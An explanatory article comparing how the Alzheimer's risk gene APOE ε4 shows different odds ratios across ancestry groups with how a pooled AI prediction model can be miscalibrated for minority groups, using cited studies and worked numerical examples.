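# Alzheimer's risk genes that act differently across ancestries, and AI models whose errors differ by group

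## Risk genes, ancestry groups and model errors: the background

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, and *APOE* is the gene with the strongest influence on its usual, late-onset form. One version of the gene, ε4 (epsilon 4), raises the odds of the disease in most populations studied, but by different amounts. In *APOE Genotype and Alzheimer Disease Risk Across Age, Sex, and Population Ancestry*, Belloy, Andrews and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 68,756 people and found that one copy of ε4 was associated with about 4.5 times the odds of the disease in East Asian participants and about 1.9 times the odds in Hispanic participants.

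The accuracy of an AI model can also vary between groups, in a way that looks similar. Suppose a hospital has a dementia model that is right for 93% of its patients. The *APOE* finding is not direct evidence that the model does worse for some groups of them, because an odds ratio describes how a gene relates to a disease, while the 93% describes how often the model's answers are correct. Nobody appears to have argued the comparison at length in print, so anyone who wants to make it has to draw on two literatures that developed separately.

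### *APOE* and its three versions

The *APOE* gene encodes apolipoprotein E, a protein that carries cholesterol and other fats between cells. The protein is a chain of 299 amino acids, and its three common versions differ at only two of them (Belaidi, Bush and Ayton, 2025, *Apolipoprotein E in Alzheimer's disease*). At positions 112 and 158, ε2 has two cysteines, ε4 has two arginines, and ε3 has one of each. These differences change the protein's shape, its stability and how strongly it binds to the receptors that take it into cells. Researchers agree that the risk of Alzheimer's is usually highest with ε4, lower with ε3 and lowest with ε2, but they are still working out how ε4 causes damage.

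Everyone inherits two copies of the gene, so a person can be ε3/ε3, ε3/ε4 or another pair. *Association of apolipoprotein E variants on Alzheimer's disease in Latin America* estimates that about 78% of copies worldwide are ε3, 14% are ε4 and 8% are ε2. Researchers usually take ε3/ε3 as the reference because it is the most common pair, which can make ε3 look harmless. In *The proportion of Alzheimer’s disease attributable to apolipoprotein E*, Williams, Heikkinen and colleagues (2026) used the rare ε2/ε2 pair as the reference instead. Among 289,150 Finns aged 60 or over, people with ε3/ε3 had about 2.3 times the Alzheimer's risk of people with ε2/ε2. Whether a gene version "raises risk", and by how much, depends on the group it is compared with.

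### What an odds ratio means for one person

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 50% is odds of 1, and a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. If *a* carriers of ε4 fall ill and *b* do not, while *c* people in the reference group fall ill and *d* do not, then

odds ratio = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*

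Geneticists use this measure largely because of how they recruit. In a case-control study, they compare people who have the disease with people who do not. The researchers therefore choose the proportion of ill people in the study, and George, Stead and Ganti (2020) point out in *What’s the Risk* that such a study cannot yield a ratio of risks. It can still yield an odds ratio, because if the researchers recruit twice as many healthy people, *b* and *d* both double and *ad*/*bc* stays the same.

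But odds ratios are easy to misread. For a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, but for a common one it overstates the change in risk. With an odds ratio of 3.5, a risk of 1% rises to 3.4%, which is about 3.5 times as high, while a risk of 20% rises to about 47%, which is only 2.3 times as high. The absolute increase is still larger in the second case, at 27 percentage points compared with 2.4.

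To learn a person's own risk, researchers have to follow people over time. NIH's *Risk and future burden of dementia in the United States* (2025) describes a study that followed more than 15,000 Americans who had no dementia at 55. The lifetime risk of dementia was 39% for people with no copy of ε4, 48% for people with one copy and almost 60% for people with two, so many people with two copies never develop it. These figures cover every kind of dementia and probably understate ε4's effect on Alzheimer's risk.

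These absolute risks also depend on who takes part. In *APOE-related risk of mild cognitive impairment and dementia for prevention trials*, Qian, Wolters and colleagues (2017) followed people in four cohorts who had normal cognition at the start. Among those aged 60 to 64 with two copies of ε4, between 0% and 6% developed cognitive impairment or dementia within five years in the three cohorts that sampled the general population. In the fourth cohort, which recruited volunteers at American Alzheimer's centres, 23% did. All of these people had the same gene pair, so differences in recruitment and diagnosis are a likelier explanation for much of the gap than APOE genotype, although the numbers were small (no cohort had more than 158 people with two copies).

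When a factor's effect on an outcome differs in size between groups, epidemiologists call it effect modification. Whether they find it can depend on the measure they use. Suppose ε4 exactly doubled the risk in two populations, from 5% to 10% in one and from 30% to 60% in the other. The risk ratio would be 2 in both, but the odds ratio would be 2.1 in the first and 3.5 in the second. The methods paper *Distributional interaction* concludes that odds ratios can create a false appearance of effect modification even where fewer than 5% of people get the disease. Different odds ratios are a good reason to look closer, but they do not on their own prove that the gene acts differently.

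### Race, ethnicity and two kinds of ancestry

Most of the people Belloy and colleagues compared had reported their own race and ethnicity, which in this sense are social identities. Genetic ancestry is the geographical origin of a person's DNA, which geneticists estimate by comparing the genome with reference samples from different parts of the world. Global ancestry is the average over the whole genome, for example 80% African and 20% European. Local ancestry is the origin of one stretch of DNA, here the stretch around *APOE* on chromosome 19.

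A person whose genome is 80% African in origin can carry an ε4 copy that came, along with the DNA next to it, from a European ancestor. Several studies reviewed in *Factors Influencing Alzheimer's Disease Risk* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tie the size of ε4's effect on Alzheimer's risk more closely to the ancestry of that stretch of DNA, called local ancestry, than to the genome-wide average.

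Self-reported race and ethnicity labels match genetic ancestry loosely, some much more so than others. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) examined 230,016 genomes from a large American health study and found gradients of variation within the labels rather than sharp clusters. Participants who identified as Black or African American had 83% African ancestry on average, but 483 of them had at least 50% European ancestry. Participants who identified as Hispanic or Latino varied far more. Their ancestry was on average 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African, and the African share ranged from about 4% in New Mexico to about 32% in New York. A finding about Hispanic patients in one state may therefore not apply to those in another.

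This is why geneticists warn against substituting one of these descriptions for another. In the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), a committee of 17 experts recommended that researchers stop using race as a proxy for genetic variation. The committee argued that racial categories have political and social origins and make continuous variation look like separate natural kinds. It also recommended that researchers measure environmental factors directly where they can, and not attribute unexplained differences to race or ethnicity. In *Guidance on use of race, ethnicity, and geographic origin* (2024), the journal editors Feero, Steiner and colleagues broadly agreed, but they still supported using race and ethnicity in research on unequal health care, where social identity is what matters.

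Adjusting for a few recorded factors does not show that a remaining gap in Alzheimer's rates is genetic, because unrecorded factors, from income to the quality of medical care, could still explain it. In their review, Zhang and colleagues list American studies in which Black participants had higher rates of Alzheimer's than White participants. They accept that genetic background most likely explains the gap, because the studies took account of education, vascular disease and other illnesses.

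Someone who tests an AI model has the same difficulty and usually less information, because hospital records are much more likely to include self-reported race than a genome. If a model's errors followed local ancestry, the recorded labels would reveal only part of the pattern. A hidden subgroup is a set of cases on which a model performs differently but which no recorded label identifies.

### The error profile of a model

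Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. It mixes two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms, which can have very different costs. A model's error profile keeps them apart. Suppose that a model screens 1,000 people for a disease and that 100 of them have it:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 90 | 90 |
| Model does not flag the person | 10 | 810 |

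The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it catches, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. A model that never flagged anyone would also be 90% accurate here, but its sensitivity would be zero.

Most such models produce a score or a probability, and someone then chooses the cut-off above which a person is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that, for example, 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the disease. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the model ranks people. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so guessing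 gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but 20% of the people with a stated risk of 10% would have the disease.

Polygenic risk scores predict disease by adding up the estimated effects of many gene variants. Researchers judge these scores with the same measures. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting any of these measures separately for each group.

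### How an average can cover a difference

The model with 93% accuracy might be about equally accurate for everyone. It might also be 95% accurate for group A, which makes up 90% of patients, and 75% accurate for group B, which makes up the other 10%:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.93

Patients in group B get a wrong answer five times as often as patients in group A, but overall accuracy is only two points lower than it would be without group B. A smaller group would lower it even less. If group B were 1% of patients, overall accuracy would be 94.8%.

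Reporting accuracy by group would expose that difference, but it may not expose others. Suppose the model is 90% accurate in two more groups, C and D, each with 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease. In group C, the results are those in the table above, so the model misses 10% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 10%. In group D, it misses 50 of the 100 cases, or 50%, and wrongly flags 50 of the 900 healthy people, a false-positive rate of about 5.6%.

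An ill person in group D is five times as likely to go undetected as an ill person in group C, even though accuracy and prevalence are the same in both groups. A doctor who saw only the flagged patients would not notice this difference, because half of them are ill in each group (90 of 180 in group C and 50 of 100 in group D).

### Three claims to keep apart

Simple arithmetic shows that a model can perform well overall and still fail one group badly. *APOE* is a plausible real case of one way this can happen, in which the same input carries different risk in different groups (outcome shift). Groups can also differ in their inputs while the same inputs carry the same risk in each (covariate shift).

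Evidence about a gene cannot show whether such failures are common among AI models. Finding out requires measuring many models on many groups and checking how researchers chose them, since a collection of striking failures would not show how often failures happen.

The most ambitious claim is that the group differences in AI models and the group differences in *APOE*'s effect share a cause. They could look alike and have quite different origins. For example, a model that reads photographs of skin may do badly on dark skin because its developers had few such photographs, and adding more might well fix it. A dementia model may instead give ε4 the same weight for everybody. If ε4's true effect differs between populations, data from more patients would not fix that model, because no single weight is right for all of them. Both models would show a gap between groups in a disaggregated evaluation,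 and the developers could not tell from the size of the gap which problem they had.

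## How much APOE's effect differs between populations

Geneticists have reported since the 1990s that ε4's effect differs between populations, so giving it the same weight for everybody may be a mistake. In 1997, Farrer and colleagues pooled earlier studies that included more than 5,000 people with Alzheimer's disease, and Zhang and colleagues list the odds ratios in their review. The odds ratio was 5.6 with one copy of ε4 and 33.1 with two copies in Japanese participants, 2.7 and 12.5 in White participants, 2.2 and 2.2 in Hispanic participants, and 1.1 and 5.7 in African Americans.

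Oddly, the second copy of ε4 seems to add no further risk in the Hispanic figures. Chance is a likely reason. Belloy and colleagues point out that the 1997 samples of Black, East Asian and Hispanic people were small, and they set out to repeat the comparison with far more people from these groups.

### The 2023 comparison

Belloy's team took genetic data from case-control, family and longitudinal studies in public repositories. They kept people over 55 and removed close relatives, which left 34,021 White, 7,145 Black and 5,738 Hispanic participants. For each *APOE* genotype, they estimated the odds of Alzheimer's relative to ε3/ε3, adjusting for sex, global ancestry, and the cohort and laboratory platform that each person's data came from.

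For the East Asian group, 21,852 people from Japan and Korea, they had only published results, so they combined those of the 1997 study with those of *APOE Promoter Polymorphism-219T/G is an Effect Modifier* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which covered 19,398 Koreans and Japanese. The highest estimate in the 2023 study therefore depends partly on data from the 1990s.

| Genotype, compared with ε3/ε3 | East Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |
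|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε3/ε4 | 4.54 (3.99–5.17) | 3.46 (3.27–3.65) | 2.18 (1.90–2.49) | 1.90 (1.65–2.18) |
| ε4/ε4 | 25.1, from Choi and colleagues | 13.04 (11.31–15.04) | 6.49 (5.07–8.31) | 3.62 (2.56–5.11) |
| ε2/ε2 or ε2/ε3 | 0.97 (0.77–1.23) | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) | 0.69 (0.57–0.84) | 0.89 (0.72–1.10) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how much chance could have shifted each estimate. The first row means that if 10% of people with ε3/ε3 developed the disease in every group, one copy of ε4 would raise the risk to about 34% in the East Asian group, 28% in the White group, 20% in the Black group and 17% in the Hispanic group.

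Most of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. If one copy of ε4 had the same effect in Black and White participants, fewer than one in a billion such studies would find a gap as large as the one Belloy's team found. The equivalent figure for Hispanic and White participants is even lower. The estimates for one copy do not differ significantly between Black and Hispanic participants (P = 0.16). The estimates for two copies do (P = 0.007), although only 188 Hispanic participants had that genotype.

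The effect of the protective version, ε2, also varied. It roughly halved the odds of Alzheimer's in White participants and lowered them by about 30% in Black participants. Belloy's team detected no protection in Hispanic or East Asian participants, though the Hispanic confidence interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Among Hispanic participants, the odds ratio was 1.11 for people with one copy each of ε2 and ε4, compared with 1.90 for ε3/ε4, so ε2 may offset ε4 even in a group where it has little effect by itself. Belloy's team saw the same pattern in East Asian participants and know of no biological mechanism for it.

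### How stable the ranking is

A second large analysis, *Deviations from additivity in APOE4-mediated late-onset Alzheimer's disease risk* (Durodoye, Ciesielski and colleagues, January 2026), covered 42,015 people aged 60 or over. Their data came from an American consortium that had also supplied data to Belloy's team, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples. With one copy of ε4, the odds ratio was 4.9 in East Asian, 4.0 in White, 2.9 in Hispanic and 2.6 in Black participants. The order was the same in the 2023 study, except that the odds ratio was higher in Black than in Hispanic participants.

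The results for two copies disagree much more. Durodoye's team found odds ratios of 41.5 in East Asian participants (22.1–88.8), 15.7 in White participants (13.8–17.8), 15.4 in Hispanic participants (8.2–31.3) and 9.6 in Black participants (7.5–12.3). Their Hispanic estimate is more than four times Belloy's 3.62, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

Several differences between the studies could be responsible. Durodoye's team had only 1,646 Hispanic participants, and just 13 of the healthy ones carried two copies of ε4. The team compared carriers with everyone who lacked ε4, including people with ε2, while Belloy's team compared carriers with people who had ε3/ε3. Durodoye's team also adjusted for age, which matters because its healthy Hispanic participants were typically eight years younger than the ill ones. The East Asian figure is also uncertain, since only nine healthy participants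 in that group had two copies of ε4.

In every one of these comparisons, ε4 had a larger odds ratio in White Americans, East Asian Americans and Asians than in Black Americans, so this difference is fairly certain. The ranking of Hispanic participants is much less certain.

Durodoye's team mainly wanted to test geneticists' usual assumption that ε4 acts additively, meaning that each copy multiplies the odds of Alzheimer's by the same amount. If one copy multiplies the odds by 4, two copies should multiply them by 16. In White participants, two copies multiplied the odds by 15.7, close to the predicted 16.0. In East Asian participants, two copies multiplied the odds by 41.5, well above the predicted 26.5 (P = 0.01).

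The team also added a term to the model for departures from this rule, and it was significant only in Black participants. The second copy again seemed to raise the odds by more than the first. The team ran many tests without correcting for their number, so neither departure is firmly established. But the rule fits best in the group that supplied about three-quarters of the participants, so the pooled data could hide its errors in other groups.

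The effect of ε4 also varies within these groups. In the studies that Zhang's team tabulate, one copy of ε4 had an odds ratio of 2.7 among Han Chinese, about half the Japanese figure and equal to the 1997 White figure. Belloy's team warn that their East Asian estimate may not apply to Chinese people. They add that more than half of their Hispanic participants were Caribbean, so the odds ratio of 1.90 may be a poor guide for a clinic whose Hispanic patients are mostly of Mexican descent.

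### Age, recruitment and diagnosis

Belloy's team also ran a survival analysis, which accounts for the age at which people fell ill. It gives a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which carriers develop the disease at a given age divided by the rate in the reference group. For two copies of ε4, the hazard ratio was 2.32 in White participants (2.27–2.38) and 2.23 in Black participants (2.07–2.40), so a difference between the two groups was no longer apparent.

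Hazard ratios and odds ratios are on different scales, so 2.32 does not contradict the odds ratio of 13.04 for the same White participants. It is harder to explain why one method shows a twofold gap between the groups and the other shows none. The survival analysis is not enough reason to reject the first result, because many of its participants were already ill when they joined a study, and its rates are not those of the general population. The size of the Black–White gap for ε4/ε4 will remain uncertain until someone repeats the analysis in a sample drawn from the population.

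The size of the gap between Black and White participants also depends on where researchers recruit. When Belloy's team looked only at studies that had not recruited from the community, the odds ratios for ε3/ε4 and ε4/ε4 in Black participants rose towards those in White participants. The team's overall conclusions held in these checks.

Age at recruitment can also distort an odds ratio. Some young, healthy participants will develop Alzheimer's later, and ε4 carriers are over-represented among those who do, which makes ε4 look less harmful than it is. The healthy Hispanic participants in the 2023 study were on average five years younger than the Black and White ones, which probably lowered the Hispanic estimates somewhat. Age cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the Hispanic estimates were still the lowest when Belloy's team compared people of similar ages. The East Asian odds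 ratio was the highest even though the same bias would have lowered it, since most of Choi's participants came from a Korean population study with a mean age of 55.

Alzheimer's may be misdiagnosed more often in some groups than in others, which would make ε4's effect look weaker in those groups. Suppose that 20% of healthy people carry one copy of ε4 and that its true odds ratio is 3.5, so about 47% of people with Alzheimer's carry it. If 30% of the people diagnosed with Alzheimer's actually have another illness unrelated to ε4, about 39% of those diagnosed would carry it, and the measured odds ratio would fall to 2.5.

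There is some evidence that this happens. *Differences in amyloid PET positivity based on ethnoracial group* (2026) reports brain scans of Americans with cognitive impairment for amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease. The scans were positive for 50.1% of Black participants and 45.6% of Latino participants, compared with 60.0% of everyone else. Not all of these people had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, so the scans do not show how often doctors misdiagnose the disease, but they suggest that similar symptoms more often have another cause in Black and Latino patients. Belloy's team repeated their analysis using only diagnoses that doctors had made without an autopsy, and got consistent results. This addresses the fact that more White participants had their diagnosis confirmed after death, but not the possibility that doctors' diagnoses are less accurate for some groups than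 for others.

Ancestry explains at most part of the pattern. Among Black participants, those with more African ancestry had lower odds ratios for ε4, which fits a genetic explanation. Among Hispanic participants, global ancestry did not explain the low estimates. Ancestry around the *APOE* gene might explain them better, but Belloy's team did not measure it. They also could not examine income, schooling, vascular disease or medical care, any of which could change ε4's effect.

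### Risk among people without ε4

An odds ratio compares carriers with non-carriers, so it can be low because carriers are at low risk or because non-carriers are at high risk. Three invented populations show how different these are:

| Population | Risk without ε4 | Risk with one copy | Increase | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% | 18 points | 3.5 |
| B | 20% | 38% | 18 points | 2.5 |
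| C | 20% | 28% | 8 points | 1.6 |

In populations A and B, ε4 adds the same number of cases per hundred carriers, but the odds ratio is lower in B. The odds ratio in C is less than half that in A, even though carriers in A and C have the same risk. A doctor who heard that "ε4 matters less in population C" and reassured carriers there would be making a serious mistake.

Tang and colleagues (1998) found a pattern close to population C's when they followed older people in northern Manhattan in the 1990s who did not have Alzheimer's at the start. Among people without ε4, African Americans had about four times the risk of White residents by the age of 90, and Hispanic residents had about twice the risk. Among people with ε4, the three groups had similar risks. The relative effect of ε4 was therefore low in African Americans and Hispanics because people in those groups who did not carry it already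 had a high risk.

Later cohort studies found a similar pattern. Zhang's team reports that Evans and colleagues, studying Chicago residents, found that ε4 raised the incidence of Alzheimer's less in African Americans than in White people, but from a higher starting level. Another cohort study, in northern California, found that African Americans developed the disease at 1.73 times the rate of Asian Americans, who had the lowest rate. Durodoye and colleagues quote estimates of the chance that a 65-year-old American develops dementia within 25 years: 38% for African Americans, 32% for Latinos, 30% for White people and 28% for Asian Americans. This order is almost the reverse of the ranking by odds ratio.

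These published figures allow a rough calculation. Durodoye's team put the frequency of ε4 at 14% of gene copies in White populations and 19% in African ones, so about 26% and 34% of people carry at least one copy. Combining these shares with the dementia risks above and Belloy's odds ratios for ε3/ε4 gives the following:

| | Risk without ε4 | Risk with ε4 |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | about 23% | about 51% |
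| African Americans | about 32% | about 50% |

The calculation applies an odds ratio for Alzheimer's to every kind of dementia, and it treats people with two copies as if they had one. Still, it shows that carriers in both groups could face the same risk even with an odds ratio of 2.18 in one group and 3.46 in the other. The effect of ε4 would still differ, since it would add about 28 percentage points in one group and 18 in the other. But that difference might come from whatever raises the risk of African Americans who do not carry ε4, such as vascular disease, poverty or other genes, and ε4 itself might work the same way in everyone.

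Groups with more ε4 tend to have lower odds ratios, but a high frequency does not lower an odds ratio by itself, because it raises the number of carriers among ill and healthy people alike. The odds ratio falls when carriers are more common among healthy people without being correspondingly more common among patients. *Biobank-scale genetic characterization of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias across diverse ancestries* (Khani, Akçimen and colleagues, 2025) compared 25,001 people with dementia and 93,542 without it, from five large datasets and 11 ancestry groups. It found this pattern for the ε4/ε4 genotype, which was about as common in Alzheimer's patients of African ancestry as in those of European ancestry, but substantially more common in healthy participants of African ancestry than in healthy participants of European ancestry.

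That fits the lower odds ratios for Black participants in the other studies, and Khani's team grouped people by genetic ancestry instead of self-reported race. But they reported genotype frequencies, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after adjusting for age or how each dataset recruited people. Very little of the evidence comes from Africa. Harerimana, Goate and Bowles (2022), in *The influence of 17q21.31 and APOE genetic ancestry on neurodegenerative disease risk*, report ε4 frequencies of about 40% in some central and southern African populations and describe the data on ε4's effect on disease risk worldwide as sparse and inconsistent.

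### Amyloid and blood markers

Measuring amyloid in the brain avoids some of the problems with diagnosis. If ε4's effect looked weaker in Hispanic people only because more of them were misdiagnosed, its link to amyloid should be as strong in them as in other people.

In a study published in *Alzheimer's & Dementia*, researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) tested this using scans from five existing studies, with data on 17,017 older adults, of whom 1,427 were Hispanic. *USC study finds key Alzheimer’s risk factor may behave differently* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that White participants with ε4 were more than four times as likely to show amyloid pathology as those without it, while Hispanic participants with ε4 were about two and a half times as likely. An earlier summary of the work, *Association of APOEε4 with Centiloids in Hispanic and non‐Hispanic white cohorts* (Xiao,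 Blazhenets and colleagues, 2025), reported that 52% of White and 32% of Hispanic participants had a positive scan. Because positive scans were so common, the "four times" is almost certainly a ratio of odds, not of risks.

This is good evidence that mistaken diagnoses do not fully explain the difference. It is not conclusive, because the five studies recruited people for different purposes, and a Hispanic volunteer in one may not be comparable with a White patient in another. Xiao, who led the study, stressed that the findings do not mean Hispanic adults have a lower risk of dementia. Their overall burden of dementia is higher, and Xiao suggested that amyloid may be a less common cause of it.

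The evidence from blood tests is less consistent. Cheung, Anita and colleagues (2026), in *APOE and plasma AD biomarkers*, studied 6,118 Hispanic and Latino adults from four American cities, with an average age of 62. One of their measures was the ratio of two forms of amyloid in the blood, which falls as amyloid builds up in the brain. Each copy of ε4 lowered this ratio by 0.23 standard deviations. Earlier studies of people of European ancestry found 0.21, so ε4 does not look weaker in Hispanic people on this measure.

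Cheung's team measured p-tau181, a form of the tau protein that rises in the blood in Alzheimer's disease, and found that ε4 raised it less in Hispanic people with more African ancestry. Their estimates imply an increase of about 0.31 standard deviations per copy at 4% African ancestry, the average in their Mexican group, and about 0.11 at 44%, the average in their Dominican group. But this was the only significant result among 24 tests of the same kind (two gene versions, four blood markers and three ancestries), and chance alone would produce about one. They found no significant effect of ancestry around the *APOE* gene. The evidence for differences between national background groups was somewhat stronger, which is another reason to distrust a single figure for "Hispanic" patients.

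### Other variants, and differences that are not about ancestry

Like *APOE*, the gene *ABCA7* seems to affect Alzheimer's risk differently across populations. It codes for a protein that moves fats across cell membranes. Reitz and colleagues reported in 2013 that one *ABCA7* variant raised the odds of Alzheimer's by about 80% in African Americans. The variants known from people of European ancestry raised the odds by only 10 to 20%.

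This difference runs in the opposite direction from the one for ε4. Misdiagnosis would make every risk gene look weaker in the group where it was more common, so it cannot explain why this gene looks stronger there. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers measured different variants in the two populations. The gene may contain a more harmful variant that is common in one population and rare in the other.

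People with the same *APOE* test result can have different DNA, even within the gene itself. The variant R145C, which changes the protein at position 145, occurs almost entirely in people of African ancestry. Le Guen and colleagues found in 2023 that, among people of African ancestry with the ε3/ε4 genotype, those who also had R145C had roughly two to three times the odds of Alzheimer's. A standard *APOE* test covers only positions 112 and 158, so the result is "ε3/ε4" whether or not a person has R145C. Few people carry the variant, and it raises risk, so it cannot explain why ε4 has a lower odds ratio in Black participants. Choi's team found a more common example of such a difference in the DNA that controls how active *APOE* is, where one variant increases risk in people with ε4/ε4 and is most frequent in East Asians.

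Effects also differ between people of the same ancestry. In White participants aged 60 to 70, Belloy's team found that ε3/ε4 raised risk more in women than in men, and they found the same in the Black and Hispanic participants combined. Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la genética del Alzheimer no actúa igual* (2026) describes a large study in *Nature Genetics* in which researchers divided people by *APOE* genotype and searched each group for other variants that affect Alzheimer's risk. The ε4 group alone included 29,122 people with the disease and 164,206 without it. Some variants had a weaker effect in people with ε4, and others had a stronger one. For instance, a variant near the gene *DDHD1* was associated with a lower risk only in people who carried ε4.

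This is effect modification by genotype, not evidence about ancestry. Two siblings could differ in this way if only one inherited ε4. A comparison of racial or ancestry groups would not reveal it, because every group contains people with and without ε4.

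## When a different effect produces a different error

If ε4's effect differs between groups, a dementia model that ignores the difference will misjudge some people's risk. The size and direction of the error depend on the odds ratios, how many people each group contributes to the data, and how common the disease is among people without ε4. The same is true of any input whose relation to the outcome varies between groups.

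### One prediction for two groups

Let *Y* be 1 if a person develops the disease and 0 otherwise. Let *X* be the information the model uses, here whether the person carries ε4, and let *A* be the person's group.

The pooled predictor, E[*Y*|*X*], is the average of *Y* among everyone with the same *X*. Because *Y* is 0 or 1, this average is the share of those people who develop the disease. The group-aware predictor, E[*Y*|*X*,*A*], is the share who develop the disease among people in the same group with the same *X*.

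No model that uses only *X* can have a lower average squared error than the pooled predictor, however much data its developers collect. So if the pooled predictor is wrong about a group, the reason is not a small sample or careless training.

Suppose there are two groups, and that people with a given *X* have a risk of *r*₁ in group 1 and *r*₂ in group 2. If group 1 supplies a share *w*₁ of the people with that *X*, and group 2 supplies the remaining share *w*₂, then

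pooled prediction = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂

The prediction is a weighted average of the two risks, so it lies closest to the risk of the group that supplies most of the people, which is usually the largest group. Subtracting *r*₂ gives the error for group 2:

error for group 2 = *w*₁(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

If group 2 makes up 10% of the people with a given input, the prediction is off by 90% of the gap between the two groups' risks for members of group 2, but by only 10% of it for members of group 1.

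### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions, although some come from real studies. The large group has 90,000 people and the small group has 10,000. Carriers make up 25% of the large group and 36% of the small one. *Impact of APOE4-related dementia risk in underrepresented groups* (Ghisays, Khajouei and colleagues, 2025) found similar shares among Americans aged 60 or over, with 24.6% of White participants and 37.6% of Black participants being carriers.

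The example uses the odds ratios that Belloy and colleagues estimated for one copy of ε4, which are 3.46 in White participants and 2.18 in Black participants. Their case-control data don't give absolute risks, so the example assumes that 10% of people without ε4 develop the disease in both groups.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Carriers of ε4 | 22,500 | 3,600 |
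| Risk without ε4 | 10% | 10% |
| Odds ratio for ε4 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| Risk with ε4 | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Carriers who develop the disease | 6,248 | 702 |

A risk of 10% is equivalent to odds of 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 3.46 gives 0.384, which is a risk of 27.8%. Multiplying them by 2.18 instead gives a risk of 19.5%. Of the 26,100 carriers, 6,950 develop the disease, so the pooled prediction for a carrier is 26.6%.

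This model is perfectly calibrated overall, since 26.6% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers develop the disease, exactly as it predicts. But it predicts 959 cases among the small group's carriers, and only 702 occur. It predicts 257 too few among the large group's carriers, which cancels the excess. If a clinic offered brain scans to everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, it would offer them to all 3,600 carriers in the small group, even though their actual risk is 19.5%.

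The developers would probably not notice the problem from the model's overall score, because the average squared error is 0.1173 for the group-aware predictor and 0.1175 for the pooled one, a difference of about 0.2%.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a general result that explains how so small a difference can conceal a larger one. They measured a group's calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed risk among its members. For squared error, this gap can be no larger than

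2 × √(*excess error* ÷ *group's share of the population*)

where the excess error is the amount by which the model's average squared error exceeds that of the group-aware predictor. In the example, the limit is 3.1 percentage points for the large group and 9.2 for the small one. The actual gaps are about 0.3 and 2.6 points, because the predictions for non-carriers are correct. A good overall score thus guarantees much less for a small group than for a large one.

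### The direction of the error

In the worked example, the group with the lower odds ratio gets predictions that are too high. This result depends on the assumption that people without ε4 have the same risk in both groups. The following table raises the risk of the small group's non-carriers and keeps both odds ratios and everything about the large group unchanged.

| Small group's risk without ε4 | Its true risk with ε4 | Pooled prediction for carriers | Pooled prediction for non-carriers |
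|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 26.6% | 10.0% |
| 15% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 18% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 10.7% |

When the small group's non-carriers have a risk of 18%, the model underestimates the risk of that group's carriers by 4 points instead of overestimating it by 7. At 15%, the prediction for carriers is right in both groups, although the odds ratios differ as much as before. The model is now wrong about the small group's non-carriers, predicting a risk of 10.4% instead of 15%. Someone who knew only the odds ratios could not tell which of these cases applied.

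The absolute risks in one American study resemble the middle row. In *The Relationship of APOE ε4, Race, and Sex*, Powell, Kuo and colleagues (2021) followed 13,782 people from four communities for up to 30 years and accounted for deaths before dementia could develop. They estimated that 47.0% of White carriers and 46.3% of Black carriers develop dementia, compared with 33.9% of White and 36.6% of Black non-carriers.

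Combining these estimates with the number of people in each category gives pooled predictions of 46.8% for carriers and 34.5% for non-carriers. The prediction would be off by about half a percentage point for Black carriers and about two percentage points too low for Black non-carriers. The estimate for Black carriers is imprecise (its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 54%), and the study counted every kind of dementia, not only Alzheimer's. Still, a model that used only ε4 would probably not have overestimated Black carriers' risk by much in this population, even though the odds ratios alone might suggest it would.

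Other studies also find that risk differs between groups for reasons other than ε4. Ghisays's team studied the health records of 85,109 people and found that, after adjusting for ε4, the rate of new dementia diagnoses was 55% higher in Black participants and 144% higher in Hispanic participants than in White participants. Hispanic people had the lowest odds ratios for ε4 in Belloy's study, so a model that ignored group could easily underestimate their risk of dementia.

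*Does ethnicity influence dementia, stroke and mortality risk?* reports that Black participants in the UK Biobank health study developed dementia at 1.9 times the rate of White participants, after adjustment for age, sex, *APOE* and other Alzheimer's risk genes. Further adjustment for lifestyle and other illnesses reduced the ratio to 1.63. Adding those factors to a model would therefore reduce its error, but probably not eliminate it.

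### Sufficient, but not necessary

If the effect of an input, such as a gene variant, differs between two groups, a model that ignores the difference must be wrong about at least one of them. If the groups had the same risk at every value of the input, its effect would also be the same, on any scale. A difference in effect therefore means that the risks differ for at least one value. The pooled prediction for that value lies between the two risks, so it is too high for one group and too low for the other.

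This holds only if both groups include people with that value and the model's other inputs do not account for the difference. The error is also not necessarily large. In the worked example, it was 7 points for the small group's carriers and 1 point for the large group's.

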